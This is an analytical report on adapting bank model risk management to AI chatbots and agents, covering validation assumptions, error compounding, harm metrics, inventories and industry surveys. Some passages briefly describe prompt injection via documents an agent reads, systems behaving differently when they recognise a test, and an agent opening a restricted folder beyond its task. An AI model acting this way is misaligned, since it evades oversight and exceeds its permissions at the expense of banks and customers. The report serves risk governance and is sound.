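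Suppose the bank now lets the chatbot ask about income and debts and tell customers how likely they are to get a loan. In Britain and Singapore the same rules still apply, but the chatbot gets a higher tier or materiality rating. In the European Union the chatbot now evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, so it would probably become high-risk and be subject to the full set of duties from December 2027.

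In the United States, whether SR 26-2 covers the chatbot depends on how the engineers build it. If the chatbot passes the customer's answers to a conventional scorecard and reports the result, the guidance covers the scorecard but not the chatbot. If the language model works out the likelihood itself, the guidance covers no part of the system, although this design is much harder to validate. An OCC examiner could still rank this system as a high-consequence use under the November framework and ask how the bank had tested it.

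## Which assumptions of model validation AI breaks

Validators can test the scorecard CC-014 because it has one purpose, turns a short list of inputs into a number, and stays the same until the bank changes it. Supervisors seldom call these properties assumptions, but their instructions depend on them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to begin with a clear statement of purpose, explain a model's mathematics in detail, and test it over a range of inputs, including extreme values. A bank can test a range of applicant incomes or credit limits, but it can't test everything a customer might type into a chat window.

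### Six assumptions and four systems

The table compares six assumptions across four systems: a machine-learning credit model the bank built itself, a vendor's language model staff use for drafting, a customer assistant that runs on that language model, and an agent that reads complaints and pays refunds.

| Assumption | Machine-learning credit model | Vendor's language model | Customer assistant | Agent |
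|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated purpose | Holds | Fails: staff use it for many tasks | Holds on paper, but customers ask what they like | Partly: the bank sets the goal, the agent picks the steps |
| Fixed mapping from inputs to a number | Holds between retrainings | Fails: prose, which can vary | Fails | Fails: a sequence of actions |
| Inputs the bank can list | Holds, though the list is long | Fails | Fails | Fails, and strangers write some of the inputs |
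| Change only at known dates | Holds if the bank controls retraining | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract and on control of the bank's own instructions | As for the assistant, and its tools change too |
| Access to the developer's documentation | Holds | Mostly fails | Holds only for the bank's own part | Holds only for the bank's own part |
| Informs decisions, does not act | Mostly holds | Holds while staff check the drafts | Partly: customers may rely on an answer nobody reviewed | Fails |

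Nearly all the assumptions of model validation still hold for the credit model. Validators can still list its variables and compare its forecasts with outcomes, but they can no longer check why the model uses each variable the way it does. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC allow for this by accepting that benchmarking or measures of interpretability may be more practical for some models than a review of the theory.

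Some of these assumptions were never quite true. If a bank automatically declines every applicant below a cut-off, its model already acts, and the bank never had the formula for the credit bureau's score. But the scorecard can only trigger an acceptance or a decline, both of which the bank chose in advance, while an agent puts together its own sequence of actions from those its tools allow.

Random variation in a language model's output is probably a smaller problem than it first appears. The model picks each next piece of text partly by a random draw, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors. But validators can ask the same question 200 times, count the bad answers and analyse the result with long-established statistical methods. The loss of a numerical output matters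 more, because somebody now has to decide what counts as a bad answer. *Managing explanations* notes that some newer uses have no readily available correct answer to test against.

Open-ended inputs limit what any test can establish. Suppose validators grade 3,000 sample conversations with the assistant and find no serious error. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 per cent, which still allows up to about 20 serious errors a day if the assistant holds 20,000 conversations a day. The bound applies only to conversations like those in the sample. The validators of CC-014 could check that model's sample against a list of the bank's sales channels, and so noticed that it contained almost nobody from the price-comparison website. Validators of the assistant can't make the same check because no such list exists for customers' questions.

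Attackers will also look for whatever the sample left out. Nagaraj and Lee treat them as the main source of extreme losses from agents. Unlike the economy, which drives credit losses, attackers respond to a bank's controls. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that the agent will read, and change them when the bank blocks the first version, so past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones. Nagaraj and Lee add that a system able to recognise a test may behave differently during it, a problem that scorecards don't have.

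Unrecorded changes to an AI model undermine its validation. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) observe in *Recursive Governance* that a vendor can alter the underlying model, so an agent that passed validation yesterday may run on different weights (the numbers a model learns in training) today, with no change recorded at the bank. A bank can sometimes negotiate a fixed version and notice of its withdrawal, but its own staff can still change an agent's purpose by editing a paragraph of instructions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what should count as a model change for AI. Without a definition, a bank cannot tell when a rule requiring re-validation after a material change applies.

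### What the vendor keeps back

Vendors can withhold information that validators would get from an in-house developer. In SR 26-2, the agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but say that MRM principles still apply. The bank can apply them to the bureau's score because it can test the score from outside.

The same approach works less well on a language model, and full disclosure would solve only part of the problem. Contracts or regulation could make a vendor disclose its training data and test results. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders find it hard to assess how the model will behave or where its abilities end. The vendor has the same difficulty, so a bank that demands documentation may be asking for an account of the model's reasoning that nobody can write.

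Regulators differ on how to treat third-party models that firms don't fully understand. The American agencies let banks rely more on testing the model from outside, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers such models not fit for purpose. Read literally, the Emirati rule excludes every large language model. The American position is more realistic, but it substitutes testing for understanding, and testing is weakest where inputs are open-ended. A bank can reduce the problem by narrowing what the model is used for. An assistant that can only choose among 300 approved answers is much easier to validate than one that writes its own, regardless of what the vendor discloses.

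### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose the refund agent takes 20 steps to handle a complaint, such as reading the message, finding the account and looking for an earlier refund. Each step is right 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

A validator who tested every step separately and passed each at 99 per cent accuracy would have approved an agent that makes at least one error on nearly one complaint in five, or about 730 a day at 4,000 complaints a day. For 99 per cent of complaints to be free of errors, the agent would have to be right 99.95 per cent of the time at each step, or wrong about once in 2,000 steps.

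The calculation assumes only that each step is right 99 per cent of the time when all the earlier steps were right, which is a weaker condition than full independence. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the share of complaints with an error stays at 18 per cent, but those complaints go more badly wrong. For example, an agent that opens the wrong account at step 2 may carry out the remaining 18 steps correctly but on the wrong customer's file.

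The figure changes when errors have a common cause. Suppose the agent reads one language badly, 1 per cent of complaints are in that language, and every step fails on them. Each step is still right 99 per cent of the time on average, but 99 per cent of complaints now contain no error. The agent takes 800 wrong steps a day in both cases, but independent errors are spread over about 730 complaints, while those with the common cause all fall on 40. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time on average, the share of error-free complaints must lie between 80 and 99 per cent, so independence is close to the worst case by this measure. A common cause is easier to fix once the bank finds it, but more dangerous if an attacker finds it first, because the attacker can then send as many such complaints as they like.

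Agents can also recover from errors. If a guardrail catches and corrects half of them before the next step, the effective success rate per step is 99.5 per cent, and about 90 per cent of complaints are processed without an uncorrected error. For all these reasons, 82 per cent is a poor forecast of how any real agent will perform, though the calculation is a good reason to test whole tasks from beginning to end.

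Even that can miss problems. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected action while pursuing its assigned goal, creating a vulnerability that is hard to spot at the time. For example, the refund agent might open a restricted folder to everyone to read an attachment, then pay the correct refund. A test that checks only the refund would record a success.

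### Putting a figure on an agent's harm

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money lost in a default, and the amount owed at the time. Nagaraj and Lee propose a counterpart for agents:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{chance of a harmful action} \times \text{severity} \times \text{reach}$$

The chance of a harmful action over *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>, where *h* is the chance at each step. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that the bank cannot undo. If the agent wrongly pays $200, and the bank detects 90 per cent of such errors and recovers the money in 80 per cent of those cases, it recovers 72 per cent on average, so the severity is $56. If the payment is irrevocable, the severity is $200 however good the bank's detection is. Reach is the number of customers, accounts or systems that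 the action affects.

The three factors tend to rise together, so a bank cannot safely multiply their averages to estimate the expected cost. Suppose a harmful action costs $100 for each customer it affects. On 99 days out of 100, the chance of a harmful action is 1 per cent and it would affect 10 customers. On the hundredth day, an attacker raises the chance to 50 per cent and the number of customers to 1,000. Multiplying the averages gives an expected cost of about $30 a day, but the correct figure is about $510.

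Nagaraj and Lee also prove that no amount of spending on detection or reversal is enough against irreversible harm, so only prevention works. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and most of the conclusion follows from that assumption. The assumption is false in a bank where an employee must release every large payment, as long as the employee reads what they release. Preventing such actions is still sensible for agents that act unsupervised. The bank should remove these agents' permission to make irrevocable payments, since it cannot rely on noticing the payments afterwards.

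*Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) starts instead from the fact that agents decide without seeing everything that matters. The refund agent doesn't know whether the shop has already repaid the customer. It forms a belief from the customer's email and some account records, then acts, and the action changes what it sees next. Mathematicians call this a partially observed Markov decision process, and it describes an agent better than a mapping from inputs to outputs does.

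Dixon's method keeps a running probability for each possible state of the world and lets a language model's opinion adjust it. In simplified form, the new belief in state *s* is

$$b(s) \propto q(s)^{\eta}\, \tilde b(s)$$

where *b̃* is the belief before the new evidence, *q* is the probability that the language model assigns, and *η* is the trust placed in the language model, from 0 to 1. Say the bank starts with a 10 per cent probability that the shop has already paid, and the language model reads the email and puts it at 80 per cent. With full trust the belief rises to 31 per cent, with *η* at 0.5 it rises to 18 per cent, and with no trust it stays at 10. This produces a record that a validator can inspect, which is a real advantage over a paragraph of reasoning. But somebody has to choose *η*, and the decision to pay may turn on that choice.

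A more serious problem is that the risk measure Dixon builds on these beliefs would rank a confident but mistaken agent among the safest, although Dixon says such an agent can be high risk. The measure multiplies how spread out the belief is, how much it has just moved, and the average loss on the worst days. When an agent is certain, its belief has almost no spread, which lowers the score. With four possible states, a belief of 97 per cent in one of them scores about an eighth as much as an even split, other things equal, even if that state is the wrong one.

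The empirical test also did not involve an agent. Dixon applied the method to daily prices for five large American companies and a fund that tracks the US stock market, using four market conditions chosen in advance, from "risk-on" to "crisis". The labels for the actual market conditions came from rules of thumb. The language model only supplied probabilities, which a fixed rule converted into investments. The test therefore concerns a language model used as one input to a conventional model, which ordinary MRM already handles fairly well.

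### Many agents in one bank

A model inventory lists models one by one, though the 2011 guidance told banks to consider how models depend on each other. Narayanan and Nagaraj want to replace the list with a map in which each agent is a point, with arrows to the agents that use its output. When an agent fails a test, software immediately blocks every agent downstream of it, and an agent without a valid status in the inventory cannot run. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked 6 others and left 10 running.

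Narayanan and Nagaraj state that the containment holds by construction, so the simulation confirms that the software follows the map but cannot confirm that errors in a real bank would. Two agents that read the same outdated policy document could share an error, yet the map has no arrow between them and nothing prompts either to declare one. Still, an inventory that can stop an agent is a clear improvement on a spreadsheet updated quarterly, and a bank could adopt it without accepting the rest of the theory.

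Their monitoring proposal depends on a stronger assumption, that an agent's written reasoning reflects what drives its actions. The software compares this reasoning with at least 500 examples collected during validation and raises an alarm when it drifts. One useful finding from the simulation was that a common way of setting the alarm threshold wrongly flagged roughly 90 per cent of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed.

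They also consider it a strength that their scoring never moves an agent into a higher risk tier just because it has many tools. This prevents a large number of harmless tools from making an agent look dangerous. But two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read customer files and send email can leak the files. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes this as one of six ways in which acceptable parts can add up to an unacceptable whole. The three work at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander and write in their own names.

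The main example concerns applicants with short credit histories. A lender is less sure of their creditworthiness, so a cautious component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from their estimated score. Suppose two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.60. With the simulation's starting values, the penalty is 0.09 for the one with a long history and about 0.20 for the one with a short history, which leaves scores of 0.51 and 0.40. At a cut-off of 0.45, only the first gets the loan. The local check tests whether applicants with equal adjusted scores receive equal decisions. They do, so every component passes. In a simulation with 200 such components, the gap in approval rates between applicants with long and short histories grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without a failed check.

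Much of this was built into the simulation, whose settings make each component more cautious over time and so widen the gap. The components are simple decision rules, not language models, and De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues say that the simulation doesn't estimate effects in real lending. The example shows that a consistency check doesn't test fairness, but fair-lending specialists already know this. Showing it also doesn't require a population of agents, because one component alone would discriminate in the same way.

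The broader claim is still correct, and a simpler example supports it. Suppose an applicant must pass an identity agent, a fraud agent and a credit agent, and the bank allows each agent a gap of up to 5 percentage points between two groups' pass rates. Each agent passes 95 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other, so all three meet the limit. After three stages, 86 per cent of the first group and 73 per cent of the second remain, a gap of 13 points. Validators who review the model inventory one entry at a time would miss this gap unless they also compared final approval rates.

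De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose monitoring an agent's whole pattern of decisions as well as forbidden outcomes. In a second simulation, this method gave a median warning of 65 time steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. The earlier warning is unsurprising, because they designed the drift to begin among harmless actions and spread to forbidden ones later. A bank's agent might go straight to the forbidden action, in which case the extra monitoring would not help.

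### One model behind many firms

If several banks build agents on the same vendor's model, a fault in that model can reach all of them on the same day. Suppose the losses of each agent have a standard deviation of *σ* and any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*. The standard deviation of the average loss across *N* agents is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

With no correlation, averaging over 100 agents reduces the standard deviation from *σ* to 0.10*σ*. With a correlation of 0.2, it falls only to 0.46*σ*, and adding another 900 agents barely reduces it further. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this result for extreme losses. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared part of the risk and that supervisors should limit dependence on any one model in advance.

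The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on *ρ*, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their figures as illustrative and the calibration as an open problem. Two banks using the same language model may give it different instructions, documents and guardrails, so they won't necessarily make the same mistakes. Banks also have little reason to choose a different model for variety's sake. If the second-best model makes twice as many errors as the best, a bank that adopts it harms its own customers to make the financial system slightly safer.

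In 2024 Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that widespread use of a few similar generative models could lead to herding and contagion in markets, according to American Banker's *Bank regulators have concepts of a plan to deal with AI*. A single bank's MRM can't address that risk, because the bank doesn't know what its competitors use, but it can address the same problem within the bank. The agencies told banks in both 2011 and 2026 to consider common assumptions and dependencies among their models, and adding a column to the inventory for the underlying language model would be an easy first step. Validators also need this information, because if they use one vendor's model to grade an assistant that runs on the same model, agreement between the two is much weaker evidence than a match between CC-014 and the bureau's score.

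### The case for keeping the framework

The organisation of MRM remains useful for AI. A chatbot's testers need independence from the people who want to launch it for the same reason that a scorecard's validators do. A bank still has to list its systems in order to control them, and to spend more effort on those that could do more harm. Nagaraj and Lee, who take the risks of agents seriously, conclude that the inventory, the three lines of defence and the review of a system's design carry over, and that effective challenge and monitoring carry over in part. A new framework for AI would not by itself provide the authority that was missing when banks ignored Darrell Duffie's warning.

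A separate regime for AI also divides responsibility for review. For example, the loan chatbot collects a customer's details and passes them to a scorecard. Under two frameworks, one team tests the conversation and another tests the score, and each may assume that the other has checked whether the chatbot records "about 40 thousand before tax" correctly. The bank also reviews the same vendor twice, and a product manager has a reason to describe each new system as whichever type gets the lighter treatment. Harker is broadly against a separate regime, as was Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve in 2024, when she questioned whether it made sense to regulate AI as a category.

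Sultan Meghji argues in a newsletter that banks should put their high-risk AI through their existing model risk programme, without a new committee, a new policy or eighteen months of consultants. Where the programme falls short, for instance because outputs vary or a vendor keeps updating its model, they should document the gap and the control that compensates for it. Stanley (2026) adds in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the risks of generative AI while regulators hold back definitive guidance.

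Critics of MRM sometimes understate what it already requires. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) calls its stages ineffective for generative AI, partly on the grounds that MRM relies on "one-time validation". But the 2011 guidance asked for ongoing monitoring and a review at least once a year, and a footnote told banks to apply rigorous controls to qualitative methods that fell outside the definition of a model. The paper makes a stronger case that many banks still monitor through periodic manual reviews, which are too slow for a system that acts all day, but banks can monitor more often without replacing the framework.

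### The case for changing the methods

The case for adapting is that Meghji's advice doesn't go far enough. If a bank has to record a gap and a compensating control for nearly every test in the validation manual, it is relying on those controls to validate the model, and somebody should set standards for them.

Explainability is the clearest example. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents on model risk from five countries and found that only a couple mentioned explainability by name. Most of them still depend on it, because without it boards can't challenge a model, developers can't document its logic, and validators can't judge whether its design is sound. Tiering makes the problem worse, because a model that nobody can explain gets a high risk rating when its use is important, and the high rating brings stricter demands for explanation. The Swiss banking-law centre CDBF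 believes such rules effectively prohibit the most advanced models when supervisors apply them strictly.

Firms do have partial substitutes. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, so a lender can say how much income and past arrears each contributed. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as a debt 15 per cent lower. All three methods describe a model from the outside, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that their descriptions can be unstable, unfaithful or plausible but wrong. Experiments have found the same problems. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite the view that people can follow only about seven rules at once, which would make a complete explanation of a large model too complicated to use.

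Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore want supervisors to recognise a trade-off between explanation and performance. Suppose a less explainable model would cut bad balances on the bank's $2.4 billion of card lending from 3.0 to 2.6 per cent, a reduction of $9.6 million. A supervisor might accept the model if the bank can still give declined applicants a reliable reason and has tested the results for discrimination. For models that set a bank's own capital, they suggest confining complex AI to certain risks or using an output floor. With a floor of 70 per cent, a bank whose standard calculation gives $100 million must hold at least $70 million, even if its model produces a lower figure. The floor limits how far capital can fall because of an error that nobody can find by inspecting the model.

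The proposal is more convincing for credit models than for generative AI, because the trade-off needs a measure of performance. A bank can show that a credit model loses less money, but to show that an assistant gives better advice, it first has to define good advice and find people to grade it. For systems that remain opaque, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that an insurer could choose a simpler model, use the complex one only to challenge the simple one, or add guardrails and human oversight. The last option replaces the need to explain the model with a need to show that the controls work.

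Kurshan and colleagues propose the most extensive changes. Software checks beside each model would respond within milliseconds, a second layer would enforce the firm's policies, regulators would run a third to look for patterns across firms, and a fourth would be for independent auditors. They say the design is compatible with existing model risk rules, so even this proposal is closer to adapting MRM than replacing it. But some of the checks would themselves be AI agents. A bank would have to enter them in its inventory, find out which vendor's model they run on, and validate them with methods it doesn't yet have.

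## What firms report in surveys and roundtables

Many banks now record AI separately from their other models and say that much of it is rarely or never tested. British firms have told regulators and consultants that they support the existing rules but doubt that their usual validation methods can continue. Firms have an interest in looking well prepared, so the gaps they admit to are generally more believable than the strengths they claim.

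### Where banks record their AI

In the annual model risk survey by the American industry association ProSight (2026), 59 per cent of respondents said their institutions record AI systems separately from other models, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. The share whose institutions assign AI policy to a separate committee or working group rose from 4 to 28 per cent. ProSight collected the answers before April 2026, when the agencies left generative AI and agents out of SR 26-2, so these changes were not simply a response to that guidance.

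ProSight gives no sample size, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 45 percentage points in one year. Even with only 30 randomly picked respondents each year, the margin of error on the change would be about 22 points. A different mix of banks or a reworded question could explain more of the rise than chance.

A bank can keep a separate list without having a separate framework. At least 31 per cent of respondents (59 less 28) keep a separate list but do not give policy to a separate committee. In those banks the model risk team may still write the rules and decide what to approve, which would count as adapting MRM.

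About half the banks in Deloitte's *EMEA Model Risk Management Survey* (2025) said they include AI and machine learning in their model risk management framework. The survey covers 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Deloitte put its AI questions only to the 67 per cent of banks that use such techniques, and 76 per cent of those, or about 44 banks, said they include them in the framework. Much of what they include is probably conventional machine learning, since detecting fraud and money laundering was the most common use.

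Fewer than 30 per cent of European banks have brought generative and agentic AI into their model risk management, according to McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*.

One bank could fit all three results. For example, it might keep a machine-learning credit model in its model inventory, and its chatbot and drafting assistant on a list run by the technology department. Such a bank includes AI in MRM but has not brought in generative AI, and it records some AI separately.

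McKinsey also asked how far banks had adapted particular parts of MRM to generative AI:

| Part of MRM | Done | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Model governance | 29% | 36% |
| Definition of a model | 32% | 32% |
| Dedicated validation team | 25% | 14% |
| Validation standards | 18% | 32% |
| Guidelines for developers | 14% | 43% |
| Dedicated validation tools | 4% | 43% |

More banks have a team to validate generative AI than have finished the standards that team would apply. The sample also appears to be small, since the percentages could all come from as few as 28 banks. In that case, the 4 per cent with dedicated tools would be a single bank.

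Of the banks in Deloitte's survey that use AI, about 60 per cent had added processes to their model risk management for AI, but only 29 per cent (about 17 banks) considered their framework fully adequate. Another 67 per cent called it adequate to some extent.

### How much of it they test

Whether a bank validates an AI system seems to depend heavily on how the bank classifies it. In ProSight's survey, 13 per cent of institutions never validate the AI systems they classify as models, compared with 42 per cent for systems in a separate AI inventory and 60 per cent for those classified as tools. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a grammar checker needs less testing than a system that scores borrowers. But a bank with a separate inventory would probably put its customer chatbot there, and only about 20 per cent of respondents validate systems in such inventories more often than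 "sometimes".

Routine testing of individual uses is also rare. ProSight found that 44 per cent of respondents do not monitor or test them, and another 31 per cent do so ad hoc. A human in the loop is by far the most common control, used by 71 per cent. Only 22 per cent test whether outputs are reasonable, 10 per cent measure how often a system invents things, and 6 per cent test for bias. Many of these systems may still be at an early stage, since only 29 per cent of respondents had any AI in continuous use under settled governance. Still, a bank that doesn't measure how often its AI is wrong can't tell what share of the errors its reviewers catch.

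British firms are also more likely to have AI policies than to monitor or test their systems. The Bank of England published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA, on 26 October. Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94 per cent had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and tests for leaks. This gap is not surprising, because writing a policy takes much less work than monitoring dozens of systems.

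The bleakest figures come from a survey that SAS and Microsoft paid for and FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, carried out. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, reports that 99 per cent of 300 bank executives said their institutions use AI in decisions, but only 18 per cent had AI governance in operation. Noto also reports that 42 per cent of banks had no "kill switch" for shutting down a misbehaving model. That gap is serious for an agent that makes payments, but less so for a drafting assistant that staff can stop using.

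Two other figures that Noto presents as signs of weak oversight are less worrying. Noto reports that 19 per cent of banks monitor drift in real time, but this would add little to a quarterly check for a model like the scorecard CC-014, whose outcomes take two years to arrive. It also reports that 36 per cent continuously retrain their AI models. Retraining can keep a model accurate, but it also changes the model after the validators have approved it.

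### Agents and vendors in British firms

The British survey gives the most detail on what firms let agents do. DIGIT reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, most often for office productivity and coding. The firms described several levels of autonomy, and one firm could report more than one:

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
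| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last figure represents about two firms, and alone it understates how much agents do without a person's approval. An agent that pays any refund below $200 and refuses the rest would be acting within predefined rules, so it could count towards the 46 per cent even though nobody approves each payment.

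No more than 9 per cent of firms used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year. The use of agents for automated messages to customers is spreading faster. Some 16 per cent of firms already used them for this, and the share would reach 34 per cent if all planned launches went ahead.

In the same survey, third-party AI accounted for 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). While 77 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had built, only 24 per cent reported it for third-party AI, and 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, which 54 per cent named, was applying model risk management principles to vendors' models.

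American banks seem to have little power over their vendors. Only 2 per cent of ProSight's respondents said vendors do very well or extremely well at describing the black-box parts of their models, about the same as in the previous two years. When a vendor falls short, 54 per cent of institutions record a validation finding and 44 per cent monitor the model more often, but 96 per cent had not ended any vendor relationship over such failings in three years. ProSight attributes this to the cost of building models in-house. Because banks rarely leave, vendors have little reason to change their models, which weakens effective challenge.

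### Staff and skills

Banks of every size told ProSight that they had too few model risk staff, and most wanted more validators and support staff. Sixty-nine per cent said cost prevented them from expanding validation, and 55 per cent cited talent. In Deloitte's survey, 39 per cent of banks using AI called skills a significant challenge, down from 42 per cent in 2023.

Deloitte found that 75 per cent of banks assign less than 5 per cent of their validation staff to AI. At a bank with ten validators, that is less than half of one person's time. This doesn't prove a shortage. If a bank had 15 AI models among 365 and divided its validators' time evenly, about 4 per cent of that time would go to AI. But AI models usually take more work to validate than an established scorecard, and the workload is growing. McKinsey reports that validation volumes rose by more than 10 per cent in a year, and that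 about 80 per cent of banks expect more models to need validation over the next year.

McKinsey suggests automation as part of the answer and says it can cut validation time by 30 to 50 per cent. But only 26 per cent of the banks in Deloitte's survey said automation had significantly improved the efficiency of validation, while 36 per cent saw no effect on efficiency and 48 per cent saw none on accuracy. Those banks answered in mid-2025 and had mainly used automation for statistical tests, so newer AI tools may save more. Even so, McKinsey's figure is better read as a possible saving than as one a typical bank should expect.

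### How far the figures can be compared

The surveys differ in who answered and who had an interest in the result.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Who ran it or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa | July to September 2025 | A consultancy that advises banks on MRM |
| McKinsey | European banks, possibly as few as 28 | 2025 or 2026 | A consultancy |
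| ProSight | US institutions, number not given | Before April 2026 | An industry association with a model validation arm |
| Bank of England and FCA | 196 firms, of which 105 answered in full | July 2026 | The regulators |
| FT Longitude, reported by Noto | 300 bank executives in 31 countries | October 2026 | SAS, which sells risk software, and Microsoft, which sells AI |

Consultancies and software companies can sell more when banks believe they are behind, so these companies have a reason to ask about gaps and publicise the widest ones. Respondents are biased towards understating gaps, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Regulators have nothing to sell, but firms may be more guarded with them than with consultants.

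Firms also choose whether to respond. The British survey was voluntary and open to all firms, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Firms that use a lot of AI probably had more to report. The 80 per cent figure for firms with agents covers only the 105 that answered in full. If none of the other 91 respondents had agents, the share of all respondents would be 43 per cent. The regulators describe the results as evidence about the participating firms, not a comprehensive assessment.

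Figures for AI systems need separate treatment from figures for firms. Wraight reports that ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of systems in the British survey, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer. A policy change at a few large banks could therefore shift the percentages for systems even if little changed at other firms. The share of systems rated highly material fell from 16 per cent in 2024 to 7 per cent, but the number of such systems rose, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled.

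The largest discrepancies between surveys come from definitions. Only 11 per cent of ProSight's respondents used agentic AI, compared with the 80 per cent in Britain a few months later. American banks are unlikely to be that far behind. The British figure includes agents that only support decisions, and the two groups of respondents may also have differed in size and in what they understood by "agent".

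Surveys also differ on how many firms have AI policies. BSA's *Are financial services firms poised to realise success from AI* describes a survey by the accountancy firm BDO in which only 32 per cent of firms had AI-specific policies and procedures. The figure in the regulators' survey was 94 per cent, but its wording also covered principles and standards, so a firm with just a page of general principles could have answered yes.

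Banks differ in what they count as a model. Deloitte notes that one bank may count a whole credit rating system as a single model while another counts each of its parts. Large banks reported an average of 365 models, but Deloitte left six banks out of that figure because they had between 1,205 and 3,774 each. Three-quarters of banks said their inventory contains at least 75 per cent of their models. These answers are partly guesses, because a bank can't accurately count models it hasn't found.

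Banks may also disagree about which of their systems the law covers. Of the AI-using banks in Deloitte's survey, 36 per cent used AI or machine learning for credit decisions, but only about 10 per cent said they had a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, a category that includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Some of the banks lend only to companies or operate outside the EU, and others may not have classified their systems yet.

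Comparisons over time are only slightly more reliable. The share of British firms using AI rose from 58 per cent in 2022 to 75 per cent in 2024 and 86 per cent in 2026, but the regulators warn that the respondents and the scope changed. The 2024 edition also measured autonomy differently. In that year, firms reported that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved automated decision-making, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). This can't be compared with the 2026 figures, which are shares of firms with each kind of agent.

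### Support for the rules, doubts about the methods

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one each for large international banks, other British banks and insurers, and it published a summary in February 2026. Participants supported the PRA's approach to AI, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But several said their firms' traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. Validators could no longer rely on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, and agents made it harder to keep a human in the loop.

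These views are compatible because SS1/23 leaves most of the method to each firm's validation manual. In many banks, the manual's steps probably still suit scorecards and capital models, so a head of validation can support SS1/23 and still find the manual unworkable for a chatbot. Several participants wanted to adapt MRM by placing more emphasis on testing and monitoring a whole AI system's results and on putting guardrails around it.

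The praise for SS1/23 is weaker evidence than the doubts about validation. The participants were speaking to their own supervisor, with observers from the FCA and the Treasury present, and a firm that fears new rules has good reason to praise the existing ones. Firms would also benefit from easier validation, but the testing and monitoring they proposed instead would cost money too. The summary doesn't name or count the speakers, so "several" could be a small minority.

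Some participants also asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice, which suggests broad principles leave firms unsure what is enough. The PRA had published slides on firms' compliance in November 2025. The Bank and the PRA have since told ministers they will build on their existing principles, which apply to any technology, according to regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026).

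Participants' second-line risk functions are cautious about AI, which may delay launches. Some participants thought this caution was right or unavoidable, while others did not. According to the summary, it may stem from a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to be able to prove full compliance. Hiring experts would help with the shortage but might not reduce the demand for proof, since a new expert may ask for just as much documentation.

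The consultancy Oliver Wyman had heard similar concerns on 9 October 2025, at a roundtable of senior heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies. The participants welcomed the clarity of SS1/23 and the higher standing it had given model risk within their firms. They also reported significant increases in headcount, because SS1/23 had brought more models and other calculations into scope. Generative AI added dependencies for them to approve, and traditional model risk management processes were not designed for that work. They found prose and other qualitative outputs expensive to validate and had not settled whether the business, the model risk team or a specialist unit should test them.

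The heads of model risk also disagreed about what counts as a model, and they acknowledged that firms have incentives to classify systems in ways that reduce the work. According to ProSight's American figures, a team that gets its chatbot classified as a tool has a good chance of avoiding validation. A broad definition like the one in SS1/23 leaves less room for this, but someone still has to apply it to each system.

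Participants wanted to monitor both AI and the people who review it, with set triggers for escalating problems. They also wanted to be able to switch from human checks to automated tests, depending on a system's scale and risk.

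## What supervisors and auditors find inside firms

When British supervisors compared banks' AI models with the banks' own policies, they found that banks had rated some models as less complex than the policies allowed. They also concluded that firms check self-updating models too rarely. Supervisors elsewhere have published less about their findings, and have mostly released good practices or the questions their examiners ask.

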